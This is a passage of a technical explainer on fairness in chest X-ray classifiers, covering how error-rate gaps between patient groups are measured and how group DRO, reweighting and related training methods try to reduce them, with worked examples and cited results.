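# Group DRO, Just Train Twice, adversarial debiasing and matching penalties as fairness methods for chest X-ray classifiers

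## What is unfair about a chest X-ray classifier, and how is it measured?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a chest X-ray and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to show some condition. Hospitals could use these scores for triage, so that the patients who look most ill see a doctor first. Since 2020, several research teams have measured the classifiers' error rates separately by sex, age and race, and have found differences between groups, sometimes large ones. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the protected attribute.

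Researchers have tried to reduce these differences by changing how they train the network. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first misclassified. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second network that predicts the patient's group. Matching penalties add a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between groups in their scores or internal features. Whether any of these methods counts as a success depends a good deal on how fairness is measured, because the measures can give quite different results.

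### From an image to a decision

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual classifier design. A long stack of layers, called the backbone, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. A final prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A network that predicts 14 conditions has 14 such outputs on one shared backbone.

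A score becomes a decision only when someone picks a threshold. Write $S$ for the score, $\tau$ for the threshold, $Y$ for the true label (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not) and $G$ for the patient's group. The prediction $\hat Y$ is 1 when $S \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. Each group $g$ then has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}_g = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = g), \qquad \text{FPR}_g = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0, G = g)$$

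The true-positive rate is also called recall or sensitivity. The false-negative rate is one minus the true-positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

Much of the fairness work uses a label called "No Finding", for which a positive is a patient whose X-ray shows nothing wrong. A false positive is therefore someone with an abnormality whom the classifier marks as healthy, and in a triage queue that person goes to the back. For a disease label such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a missed illness is a false negative. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares patient groups by false-positive rate for "No Finding" and by false-negative rate for the other labels.

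### Where the images and labels come from

Most of the evidence comes from two public collections. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images of 65,379 patients seen in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017.

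Nobody sat down to label 600,000 radiographs. Each examination already had a report that a radiologist had written in the course of ordinary care, and Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, to convert the text into 14 labels. It works in three stages:

1. It searches the report's summary section, the "impression", for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled.
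2. It sorts each mention into positive, negative or uncertain with rules about the grammar of the sentence. The order of the rules matters. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains the word "exclude", which would make the mention negative, so one set of uncertainty rules has to run before the negation rules.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. A condition that the report never mentions stays blank.

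One of the Stanford reports describes old rib fractures and a diffuse pattern in the lungs that might be an atypical infection, but no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The labeller marks it positive for lung opacity and fracture, uncertain for pneumonia, and negative for effusion and pneumothorax. It marks "No Finding" positive only when no pathology is positive or uncertain, so missing a phrase anywhere in the report can lead it to mark "No Finding" positive by mistake. "No Finding" is one of the labeller's least reliable outputs.

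In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran the same program on the Boston data. About 17% of the reports had no impression section, so for those they used other parts of the report. The program labels a report that reads "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" as "No Finding".

The prevalence of a label, meaning how common it is, varies widely between datasets and between patient groups. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, count "No Finding" on 39.7% of MIMIC-CXR images and 10.0% of CheXpert images. Within MIMIC-CXR, the figure is 63.4% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 22.9% for those over 80, and it is 44.3% for Black patients and 34.6% for White patients.

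### The underdiagnosis study

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found gaps in true-positive rates between groups in every dataset and for every label it tested. A year later, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made the problem widely known. It examined which patients a classifier wrongly marks as healthy.

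They trained a standard 121-layer network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a third collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three together (707,626 images). The networks saw only the images, not the patient's age or race. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They then set a single threshold for all patients, choosing the one that gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct). At that threshold, they compared the false-positive rate for "No Finding" across groups of patients whose images were not used in training. The networks' AUROC, the usual measure of how well a classifier ranks images, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged between 0.81 and 0.86 over all labels, at or near the best published results.

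In MIMIC-CXR, the false-positive rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was usually higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the rate was highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. CheXpert and the combined data showed the same pattern for women and younger patients, but in the NIH data the rate was highest for men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect this is because the NIH test images included only 37 "No Finding" cases from patients over 80, and because the hospital is unusual in admitting people because it is studying their illness.

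In later work, Yang and colleagues measured gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The gaps persist in newer kinds of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a network trained on pairs of images and reports without disease labels. Its "No Finding" false-positive rate differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80, and it missed disease more often in the younger women. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three large pretrained models on 1.3 million X-rays. The best AUROC was 0.968, but the largest gap in false-positive rates between age groups, across the models and classification methods, was 0.278.

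Researchers disagree about what the gaps mean. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more false positives had fewer false negatives. Random noise would raise both, so they concluded that the networks are biased towards labelling these patients healthy. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that a single threshold should produce the same pattern when prevalence differs between groups. In CheXpert, "No Finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40. If a network gives higher "No Finding" scores to a group where the label is more common, more of that group's patients, both healthy and ill, will score above the threshold, even if the signs of disease look the same in every group. Glocker and colleagues tested this by resampling the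 test images so that racial groups matched in age and prevalence, which reduced the shifts in error rates but did not eliminate them.

Bernhardt and colleagues raise a second difficulty. If doctors miss disease more often in some group, those misses appear in the test labels as well as the training labels. Judged against those labels, a network that repeats the doctors' mistakes would look more accurate and less biased than one that reads the images correctly.

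The original study partly anticipated the point about prevalence. It argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease is rarer, because a patient wrongly sent home is harmed whatever the statistical reason. That seems right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Resampling, reweighting or changing the threshold can correct a gap caused by prevalence, whereas a gap caused by wrong labels requires relabelling.

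### Measures that point in different directions

The measure that most chest X-ray papers report first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. Within a group it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\text{AUROC}_g = P(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1,\ Y_j = 0,\ G_i = G_j = g)$$

A group's AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within that group. Adding 0.2 to every score in one group leaves its AUROC unchanged but may completely change its error rates at a fixed threshold. The following invented example has eight patients in each of two groups, with the label "No Finding" and a shared threshold of 0.5.

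| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.38 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.58 |
| Scores of ill patients | 0.45, 0.32, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.52, 0.40, 0.30 |
| AUROC | 15/16 = 0.94 | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| True-positive rate | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| False-positive rate | 0/4 | 2/4 |

Each group has 16 possible pairs of one healthy and one ill patient, and the healthy patient has the higher score in 15 of them, so the classifier's AUROC is the same for both groups. At the threshold, however, it misses no ill patients in group A and half of them in group B. A threshold of 0.7 for group B alone would bring its error rates in line with group A's.

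When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR, Black patients had lower specificity (so more missed illness) and higher recall than White patients at a fixed threshold, but AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups. For age, the measures disagree about which group fares worst. AUROC is worst for the oldest patients, while the false-positive rate in the underdiagnosis study was highest for the youngest. In the same study, younger patients and women had a smaller share of wrong "No Finding" predictions than older patients and men, because fewer of them were ill.

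*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find an AUROC gap between races, averaging 0.069 across nine models on MIMIC-CXR, though it used four racial categories and ten other labels in place of "No Finding".

Calibration is a further property, and it concerns whether the scores mean what they seem to mean. A score is calibrated within every group if

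$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p,\ G = g) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ and every group } g$$

so that of the images scored 0.2, one in five is positive, whichever group they come from. Researchers usually summarise departures from this as expected calibration error: they sort the images into bins by score, take the difference between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and average those differences. In the invented example half of each group is healthy, yet the average score is 0.43 in group A and 0.63 in group B, so neither group's scores are calibrated. The practical worry, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that when calibration differs between groups, one threshold on the score amounts to different thresholds on the actual risk.

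### Two ideas of fairness, and a conflict

Measuring performance by group still leaves open what a fair result would be. Group fairness asks for equality. Its most common form in this literature is equalised odds, which requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in any two groups $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{TPR}_a = \text{TPR}_b \quad \text{and} \quad \text{FPR}_a = \text{FPR}_b$$

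Probabilistic equalised odds, a version of equalised odds for scores, requires all groups to have the same average score among positives and the same average score among negatives.

Minimax fairness asks for something else, that the worst-off group do as well as possible. If $\epsilon_g(h)$ is the error of classifier $h$ on group $g$, the minimax-fair classifier is

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\ \max_{g}\ \epsilon_g(h)$$

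Nobody knows the lowest worst-group error a real network could reach, so Zhang and colleagues compare classifiers and count the one with the lower worst-group error as fairer. Suppose one classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, and a second reaches 0.78 for both. The second is fairer if fairness means equal AUROC, but the first is fairer by the minimax criterion because its worst-group AUROC is 0.80 rather than 0.78. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off is called levelling down.

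Equalised odds has another awkward property: it conflicts with calibration whenever prevalence differs between groups. The reason takes only a few lines. Let $\pi_g$ be the prevalence in group $g$, $\mu_1$ the average score of its positives and $\mu_0$ the average score of its negatives. In a calibrated group the overall average score must equal the prevalence, so

$$\pi_g = \pi_g\,\mu_1 + (1 - \pi_g)\,\mu_0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{\pi_g}{1 - \pi_g} = \frac{\mu_0}{1 - \mu_1}$$

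Probabilistic equalised odds requires $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ to be the same in every group. The right-hand side is then the same number for every group, and only one prevalence satisfies the equation. Two groups with different prevalence therefore cannot both satisfy it unless the classifier is perfect, meaning it gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of patients aged 18 to 40 have no finding, compared with 23% of those over 80. If the average "No Finding" score were 0.7 for healthy patients and 0.3 for ill ones in both age groups, the overall average would be about 0.55 for the younger group and 0.39 for the older. The scores would be too low on average for the young and too high for the old. Correcting the calibration would mean raising the scores of the young and lowering those of the old. Ill young patients would then score higher than ill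 old patients, which breaks equalised odds in the direction that the underdiagnosis study found.

The proof applies only to average scores, so calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at a particular threshold by chance, but ordinary training does nothing to make this happen. The conflict also appeared in the "No Finding" models that Yang and colleagues trained. Models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

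### Ordinary training and two simple alternatives

The natural comparison for any fairness method is training that does nothing special. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss over all $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \ell(s, y) = -y \log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

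Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $h_\theta(x_i)$ its score $s$. The loss $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, which is small when the score is close to the label and grows steeply as the score approaches the wrong label. The formula weights every image equally regardless of group, so a group that supplies 5% of the images gets 5% of the total weight.

Balanced training changes only that. It draws images from smaller groups more often, so that all $K$ groups count equally:

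$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images from group $g$. Black patients supply 5.4% of the CheXpert images. If the groups are White, Black and Other, balancing raises that share to a third, and each image of a Black patient turns up about six times as often as before. Prevalence inside each group stays as it was, so balancing does nothing to dissolve the conflict between calibration and equalised odds. It costs almost nothing to do, and it has proved hard to beat.

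The other simple option is a separate model for each group. Each model then only has to fit its own patients, but it has far less data to learn from. A model for Black patients in CheXpert would have about 12,000 images, including those needed for testing. A hospital would also need to know each patient's group to pick the model.

All of these procedures need data held back from training, because a network can come close to memorising the images it trains on. Researchers therefore divide a collection into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing between candidate models and often for choosing the threshold, and a test set for measuring the final choice. The test set should not influence any earlier step. Glocker and colleagues used 110,280 images from MIMIC-CXR for training, 17,665 for validation and 55,262 for testing. All images of one patient have to go into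 the same set, because otherwise the network might do well on the test by recognising patients from the training set.

Researchers use the validation set mostly to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training because training cannot learn them. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The fairness methods add others, such as the penalty weight λ, which sets how much a difference between groups counts against diagnostic accuracy. Researchers usually train a model at each of many settings and keep the one that does best on the validation data. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR this way, covering every combination of four labels, four definitions of the groups, six training methods, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random starting points.

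Researchers also need a selection rule, which is the criterion for deciding which model is best. Zhang and colleagues divided their non-test data into five parts. At every setting, they trained five models, each with a different part held out, and they kept the setting with the highest average AUROC for the worst-off group. Choosing the smallest gap in error rates instead could have given them quite different models from the same training runs.

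## How does group DRO train for the worst-off group?

Group DRO builds the minimax criterion into the training loss instead of applying it only to finished classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave the method the form most later studies use. They contributed a stable training algorithm and found that the method does little for a large neural network unless something stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

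### From an unknown mix of patients to the highest group loss

A network trained on one mix of patients may later be used on a different mix that nobody can specify in advance. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses this by choosing a set of possible future populations and minimising the loss under the worst of them. If the set is too broad, training optimises for populations that will never exist. Sagawa and colleagues limit the set to any mixture of the groups in the training data and assume that patients within each group stay the same.

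Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ for that group's share of the future population. With $K$ groups, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g = 1$$

The inner maximum is easy to solve. A weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, so the sum is at most $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, and it reaches that value when the worst group has a share of 1. The objective is therefore the same as

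$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

ERM is equivalent to fixing $q$ at the groups' shares of the training data, and balanced training is equivalent to fixing each entry of $q$ at $1/K$.

The worst-off group is the one with the highest cross-entropy loss, which is not necessarily the one with the most missed illness or the lowest AUROC. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training and validation image, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes, but the trained network takes only the image as input.

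### The algorithm

The obvious procedure is to find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, all equal at the start, and shifts the weights gradually. With batches of images, each step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch and compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group in it.
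2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$, where the step size $\eta$ is a hyperparameter.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ by one gradient step that reduces $\sum_g q_g\,\ell_g$.

Suppose four age groups have constant losses of 0.40, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.62 (invented numbers), and every batch contains all four groups. After $t$ updates, each group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta\, t\, \ell_g)$, so the weights depend on $\eta$ and $t$ only through their product.

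| Age group | Loss | Weight at start | Weight at $\eta t = 1$ | Weight at $\eta t = 10$ | Weight at $\eta t = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–40 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| 40–60 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.145 | 0.000 |
| 60–80 | 0.58 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.322 | 0.018 |
| Over 80 | 0.62 | 0.250 | 0.274 | 0.480 | 0.982 |

At $\eta t = 10$, the oldest group has $\exp(10 \times 0.22) \approx 9$ times the weight of the youngest. That takes 1,000 updates with $\eta = 0.01$, 100 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 10 with $\eta = 1$. With a small $\eta$ and a short run, group DRO differs little from training with equal weights. With a large $\eta$, it soon trains on a single group. The chest X-ray comparisons have tuned $\eta$ only over a narrow range.

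In real training, as the oldest group gains weight, its loss should fall relative to the others until another group has the highest loss and starts to gain weight. If all goes well, training settles where several groups share the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps when the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that its surface curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof gives some reason to hope that the method will work for chest X-ray classifiers but doesn't guarantee it. Group DRO needs little extra computation, and its running time was within 5% of ordinary training's.

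If the loss is convex, a well-chosen set of fixed weights can achieve the same result as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

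### Why perfect training accuracy defeats it

A modern image network has enough parameters to classify every training image correctly, with a loss close to zero. The highest group loss and the average loss are then both close to zero, so reweighting the groups has little effect because it only scales gradients that have already vanished. The network's loss still differs between groups on new images, but the training loss no longer reflects that difference.

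Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on two image collections that became the standard tests. They built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a network can do well by relying on the background. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the network predicts whether the hair is blond. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In both collections, a group is a combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy for the worst group on test images, in per cent.

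| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

In the first row, every model correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in its worst group. In this setting, group DRO gained nothing over ERM on CelebA but gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

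The other rows add regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. One form is a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, whose strength Sagawa and colleagues raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another is early stopping. With either one, the network can no longer classify every training image correctly, and the training objective affects which ones it gets wrong. ERM makes its errors in the rare groups, which barely count towards the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images was only 35.7%, against 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test performance, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was up to three points lower than ERM's. With the strong penalty,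 it was 2.3 points lower on CelebA but 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a general version of the failure. In a linear model with more parameters than training images, each gradient step adds some multiple of each training image to the parameters, and the group weights affect only the size of those multiples. Whatever the weights, the parameters can only move in directions that combine the training images. If the images are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable in this way fits all the labels. Any reweighting scheme that drives the training error to zero, including group DRO, must therefore end at the same point as ERM. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that regularisation can prevent the failure only if it is strong enough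 to lower training performance noticeably. These results assume that training continues indefinitely, so a run of ordinary length can still end at a different point, as may have happened on Waterbirds.

The rows with regularisation overstate group DRO's advantage over ERM, because the same settings made ERM worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for balanced training and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Balancing across combinations of label and attribute therefore accounted for most of the improvement over ERM on both tasks. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, balancing did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO beat both by more than 11 points.

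Those figures are from 2019, and later ones vary. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists group DRO at 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) lists it at 85.0% and 86.1%. Their version of fixed weighting, which favours smaller groups by a tuned amount, reached 86.9% and 84.3%, slightly better than group DRO on Waterbirds.

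Tuning on Waterbirds was also easier than it would be in a hospital. Sagawa and colleagues gave the validation set equal numbers of matching and mismatched backgrounds for each kind of bird, and they warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that group DRO's validation accuracy on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 passes through the data, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. They instead train the backbone with ERM on one part of the data, then use group DRO on the rest to refit only the final layer, which has far fewer parameters and so is less able to memorise a small group.

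### An allowance for small groups

Even a regularised network fits small groups less reliably than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, and by 1.0 point in the largest. A small group can therefore have a low training loss and still be the worst off in practice. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance to each group's training loss:

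$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is another hyperparameter. The square root reflects theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test loss, which typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images for the four Waterbirds groups. With $C = 2$, the value that did best on the validation data, the allowances are 0.034, 0.062, 0.147 and 0.267. If the smallest group, waterbirds on land, had a training loss of 0.10 and the largest group had a loss of 0.30, their adjusted losses would be 0.367 and 0.334, so the smallest group would take priority. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.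 On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. At $C = 4$ it overcompensated on Waterbirds, so the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

The same $C$ would have very little effect with chest X-rays. The allowance would be 0.018 for a group of 12,000 images, roughly the number CheXpert has for Black patients, and 0.006 for a group of 100,000. That difference is probably smaller than most differences in loss between groups. The adjustment would matter only with a much larger $C$ or much smaller groups.

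### Grouping by attribute, or by attribute and label

Fairness studies of chest X-rays usually define groups by an attribute, such as age. The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA combine an attribute with the label, which changes what group DRO can correct.

A network that looks only at the background would call every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. Grouping the training data by background and label gives two groups in which its error rate is 100%, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Grouping by background alone combines the 56 waterbirds on land with 3,498 landbirds, so the error rate on land is only 1.6%. The error rate on water is 15%. The worst group's error rate therefore falls from 100% to 15%, even though the network hasn't changed.

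For the "No Finding" label, grouping by age alone averages the losses of healthy and ill patients together. If the network labelled too many ill young patients as healthy, low losses on the healthy majority of that age group could partly mask the errors. Grouping by age and label makes ill patients aged 18 to 40 a separate group, whose loss rises when the network labels them as healthy. This grouping is much closer to equalised odds, which also compares age groups separately among positives and negatives.

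Weighting ill and healthy patients separately worsens calibration because it changes how common illness appears to be during training. If all the age-and-label groups had equal weight, "No Finding" would make up half the weight in every age group, whereas in MIMIC-CXR it is far more common among the youngest patients than among the oldest. A network that can infer age from the image would learn scores that match the artificial 50% rate. Splitting groups by label also makes them smaller, so the estimates of their losses are noisier.

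The choice of grouping may explain part of group DRO's mixed record. Piratla and colleagues tested it on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world tasks in which the data vary between sources. On CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by label and attribute, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 56.0% to 70.0%. The other three datasets are grouped only by source, such as hospital or region, and group DRO did worse than ERM in all four comparisons. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, for example, its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with ERM's 70.3%. This difference and one of the other three are small relative to the variation between runs. Three of the four comparisons also tested the models on kinds of data absent from training, which group DRO is not designed to handle.

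### When a group's loss cannot fall

Group DRO treats a high loss as a sign that a group needs more attention. A group's loss, however, has two parts:

$$L_g(\theta) = L_g^{*} + \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^{*}\big)$$

The first part, $L_g^{*}$, is the lowest loss that any network of the chosen design could reach on that group. Better training could remove the second part, the excess loss. If one group's X-rays are harder to read, or its labels contain more errors, its $L_g^{*}$ is higher. The group then keeps gaining weight after the network has learned all it can from it, while other groups that could still improve lose weight. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) had already noted this tension with robust statistics, which discards outliers, because a cluster of badly labelled examples can look just like a neglected minority.

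Piratla and colleagues tested this objection by training a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, with 20% of the training labels flipped in the first. If the classifier cannot memorise the flipped labels, its loss on that group cannot fall below about 0.50, even if it has found the true rule, while its loss on the clean groups can approach zero. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the loss across all groups. Group DRO also did worse in a version of the experiment with a deep network and images of handwritten digits, where its worst-group accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 88.8% for their method.

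In chest X-rays, differences in prevalence can cause this problem even without label noise. In MIMIC-CXR, a classifier that ignored the image and scored each patient by the prevalence of "No Finding" in their age group would have a loss of 0.66 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.54 for those over 80. The loss is higher for the younger group because its prevalence, 63%, is closer to 50% than the older group's 23%, which makes the label harder to predict. Group DRO with age groups could therefore put weight on the young (the reverse of the invented example above) even though they are not neglected in any useful sense.

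Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested a correction for this problem. They trained models on hospital records, mostly to predict death, long stays and readmission, with groups defined by age, sex or race and ethnicity. One of their five versions of group DRO corrects each group's loss by subtracting the loss that prevalence alone would produce. With few exceptions, no version improved on ERM. When they grouped patients by age to predict death in hospital, group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients, though the corrected version worsened them least. They conclude that helping the worst-off groups may require more data or less noisy data. Chest X-ray studies use the same kinds of groups, though their models are trained on images.

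A more complete correction subtracts all of $L_g^{*}$ and minimises the largest excess loss. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. The same prediction, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for two groups, and the loss is squared error. The outcome is always 0.1 in the first group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second.

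| Prediction | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule chooses 0.6. This raises the first group's loss by 0.21 and lowers the second's by only 0.03, because nearly all of the second group's loss comes from randomness that no prediction could remove. Agarwal and Zhang also give a case that favors group DRO. Suppose one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups and another has 0.51 and 0.40, while the lowest achievable losses are 0 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. The excess-loss rule chooses the first model, which lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 but raises the second group's by 0.50. Most people would prefer the second model, which group DRO chooses.

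In practice, $L_g^{*}$ is also unknown. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it by training a separate model on each group and measuring its loss on held-out patients. In simulations where the groups' lowest losses differed and enough data were available, this reduced the worst group's excess loss from 0.508 to 0.387 in the main setting. On real heart-disease data from four hospitals, the worst excess loss instead rose from 0.197 to 0.276, because the estimate for the smallest hospital, with 123 patients, was so uncertain that a safety margin cut it from 0.238 to 0.076. Chest X-ray collections are large enough to make the estimates steadier. But if a group's labels are consistently wrong in a way that a network can learn, the errors do not raise $L_g^{*}$, and subtracting it will not reveal them.

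### A penalty to stop the weights collapsing

A cheaper response is to limit how far the weights can move. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the group weights are from equal:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,u) = \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g \log (K q_g)$$

It is zero when all groups have the same weight and largest when one group has all of it. Suppose the weights maximise $\sum_g q_g L_g - \alpha D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the losses held fixed, a little calculus gives

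$$q_g \propto \exp(L_g / \alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the four age groups would settle at the weights in the $\eta t = 10$ column of the earlier table, with the oldest at 48%. A very large $\alpha$ gives equal weights, which is balanced training. The penalty limits the damage that a group with noisy labels can do, but it limits the help for a neglected group by the same amount, because it applies to both in the same way.

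Johnny and colleagues tested the idea on chest CT scans, which are three-dimensional, so the results bear only indirectly on X-rays. A small network encodes 64 slices of each scan and combines them to classify the scan as adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma (both lung cancers), COVID-19 or healthy. There are 734 training scans and 155 validation scans. Sex and diagnosis together define eight groups, and the smallest, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has 5 training scans. The score is the F1 averaged over the four diagnoses and then over the two sexes.

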